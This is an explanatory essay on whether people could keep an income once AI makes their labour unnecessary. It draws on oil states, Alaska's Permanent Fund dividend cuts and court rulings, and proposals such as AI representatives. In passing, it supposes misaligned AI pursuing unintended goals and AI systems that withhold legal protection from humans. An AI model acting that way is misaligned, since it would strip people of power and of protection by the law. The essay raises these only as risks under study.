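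A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still spend money on them. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers do this to buy support when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove that fear, and that a ruler who has bought people off can always return to repression.

Norway shared its oil wealth widely, but it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for today's democracies, but no democracy has yet had to look after its people without needing their labour. Norway gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil and still needs people to work and pay taxes.

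Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and they would take a rise towards oil-state levels as a sign of trouble. But Norway gets 30% of its revenue from corporate taxes, close to the one-third that Congo gets from mining, so the share shows how little a government depends on its people but not how it will treat them.

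### Would rich countries keep paying?

Mechanize expects governments to spend more on social protection, because they have done so for a century. It says public social spending, which includes pensions, healthcare and unemployment benefits, rose from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% in the 21st. That range fits most rich countries, though Ireland is below it. Contrary to Mechanize's claim, the rise has not been continuous. Sweden's social spending fell from over 30% of GDP in the early 1990s to about a quarter by 2019.

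Much social spending goes to pensioners, whose labour nobody needs, and this is the best evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But pensioners vote, and all of the rise in social spending happened while governments depended on workers, so we cannot tell from the trend whether spending grew because countries were rich or because they needed people. The example of Equatorial Guinea suggests that wealth alone is not enough to make it grow.

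Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, offers a less comforting explanation of the trend, arguing that industrial countries built welfare states to head off socialist revolutions. On this account, elites who no longer depended on workers would have no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an extreme and unlikely case.

Mechanize also argues that the rich have less political power than people think. Campaign spending has only small effects on votes, and most rich countries have progressive income taxes that wealthy people would presumably like to abolish. This is a good reason to expect redistribution to last as long as elections decide who governs.

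Mechanize also calculates that if the US economy and its tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could pay every adult over $150,000 a year. That would cost about $40 trillion, or 13% of the larger economy. Social Security costs about 5% of the economy now, so besides the growth, the payments would need voters to support spending more than double that share.

Another comparison is with Qatar, where migrants make up 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. Mechanize expects humanity to be in the citizens' position, with AI systems doing the migrants' work. But Qatar's citizens receive their pensions because the state counts them as members, and a state may give very little to people it doesn't count as members, as Qatar's treatment of migrants shows.

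Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, accepts that people may lose relative power but argues that this need not hurt them. As the landed aristocracy declined, individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and most other people gained. Barnett adds that each person is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet lives safely because the law protects them. He argues that the law could keep doing so if AI systems held most of the power.

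The difficulty is that the people who make and enforce today's laws need the same protection. AI systems might want legal protection from one another without extending it to people, much as human law gives animals few rights. Duvenaud believes that the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, questions whether humanity as a whole could lose power if AI systems did what their owners wanted. It argues that income lost by workers would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them of trouble and are few enough to reach an agreement.

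The essay estimates that this kind of universal disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Concentration of power would still be bad for an unaugmented person without property. The essay grants that governments would have less reason to serve ordinary citizens.

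The distinction matters more for remedies. If a small group of people holds the power, others can still tax them, sue them or vote them out. The essay also predicts that people will see a gradual problem coming and respond to it with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues worry that votes, strikes and protests would lose force as the problem develops.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's yearly oil dividend shows how a payment that does not depend on work can shrink. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the state may invest but not spend. A separate law set the dividend by taking 21% of the fund's net income over the previous five years and dividing half of that equally among eligible residents. The total came to slightly more than half of the fund's average yearly income over that period.

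In 2016 the legislature approved $1.362 billion under this formula. After lawmakers failed to agree on how to close a multibillion-dollar budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker cut the amount to $695.65 million (Bohrer 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds*). Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,000. Overriding the veto would have taken three-quarters of the legislators, and they never held a vote.

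A state senator and two former legislators sued and lost. The Alaska Supreme Court's decision in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) depended largely on the word "provided". Alaska's constitution forbids earmarking state revenue, except "as provided in" the section that created the fund. The judges took "provided" to mean "supplied", and the only earmark in that section is for money going into the fund. The state needs another constitutional amendment to spend the principal, but the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

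McGee (2020), in *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right*, argues that this is neither a common nor an ordinary reading of the word. But the ruling was consistent with the court's earlier decision to let a previous governor veto bonuses for older residents that a statute required the state to pay. The legislature had also voted on the dividend money every year since 1982, apparently as a legal precaution. The weakness had existed for 34 years before a governor used it.

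The legislature itself reduced the dividend in 2017, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017). The 2025 payment of $1,000 was the smallest ever when adjusted for inflation, the public broadcaster KTOO reported in *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). The table shows what politicians proposed for 2026 and what people got.

| Stage | Payment per person |
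|---|---|
| Governor's budget | About $3,600 |
| House Finance Committee | About $3,800 |
| Full House | About $1,500 |
| Senate | $1,000, plus $150 for energy costs |
| Final | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs |

The larger sums would have used up about half of the state's main savings account, and three Republicans helped vote them down (KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026)). The final figures are from El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026).

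The fund kept growing, reaching $91.9 billion, and sent the state $3.8 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). A $1,000 dividend costs less than a fifth of that transfer. The rest pays for public services in a state with no income tax or statewide sales tax.

Senator Bert Stedman asked whether Alaskans wanted a school for their children or large dividend cheques (KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026)). But economists told KTOO that dividend cuts work like a regressive tax. A $1,000 cut takes 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income.

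Alaska's politicians cut the dividend through ordinary democratic bargaining, when residents could vote and most could find work. If a governor had halved an income floor worth the full $20,000 basket in the same way, the ratio for someone with no other income would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.5 in a single year.

### Four ways to make a promise last

A constitutional guarantee would have to cover the payment as well as the fund behind it. Amending Alaska's constitution takes two-thirds of both legislative chambers and a majority of voters, so a single governor could not have cut a dividend written into it. But a fixed formula could leave schools short of money in a bad year. A clause could allow emergency cuts that expire after a year, though repeated emergencies would be a sign that the guarantee was weakening. Judges could also narrow the guarantee through interpretation, as they did with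 the word "provided".

If the payment were a person's property, they could enforce their claim to it in court. Congress can cut Social Security with an ordinary law, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that paying into the system does not create a property right to benefits. Individual accounts are safer, but governments can still take them, as Argentina's did in 2008 with private pension accounts worth about $30 billion. Owners can also sell their claims, as many Native American families sold their land after the Dawes Act.

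Governments would find it harder to seize assets that most voters own. A majority of Americans own some stock, so seizing index funds would be very unpopular. But wide ownership can disappear without any change in the law, as new firms dilute old owners and poor families sell. The key measure of this protection is the share of chips, land and company stock that the poorer half of the population owns.

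In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt prefers to give each person an AI representative, a capable system that is loyal to them, pursues their interests and warns them when they are losing influence. It might notice that shareholders no longer control a company, or that voters are about to lose control of a government.

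Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that the AI companies could not decide whom the models serve. The outside firms would compete over how faithfully their versions served the user, and the AI companies could still earn about as much as before. Some restrictions would have to remain to keep people from using the models to make biological weapons.

Commenters objected that until AI is very capable, skilled lawyers and officials will use it better than ordinary people do. They also objected that once AI is that capable, someone will have to pay to run an AI representative for people with no income, and a government that pays could require it to put the government's laws first. One commenter expected that a person with a single older model would lose the argument to a government running tens of thousands of newer ones. Another asked what a representative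 could bargain with if its client had nothing to offer.

That last objection is hard to answer. A representative can help people use a vote, a share or a legal claim, but can't substitute for one. People may not even notice when their representative is inferior, since the employees in Anthropic's market experiment rated their deals as equally fair whichever model represented them. One commenter replied that the powerful are not a single bloc. Politicians and companies who disagree need allies, so even weak groups may have something to trade.

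| Safeguard | Who could undo it | Signs that it is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional guarantee | A supermajority with voters' approval, or judges | Repeated emergency cuts, late payments |
| Payment as personal property | A legislature that taxes or seizes it, or owners who sell | New taxes on accounts, limits on withdrawals |
| Widely held assets | Nobody in particular, through sales and dilution | The poorer half owns a falling share |
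| AI representatives | AI companies, or whoever pays for the computing | Public models fall further behind those that companies and governments use |

The safeguards could back one another up. If a floor has a 2% chance of failing for good each year, it has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. The chance that at least one floor lasts that long is 60% with two independent floors, each large enough to live on, and 74% with three.

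In practice, though, these protections would not be independent of one another. A government that no longer needed its people could rewrite the constitution, tax their accounts and control their AI representatives in the same year. Kulveit and colleagues expect failures to spread from one area to another, because companies that gain economic power can use it to change laws and public opinion. The protections would be safer if different bodies controlled them, as with a national pension, city housing and shares held abroad. They would also be easier to win while governments still need workers.
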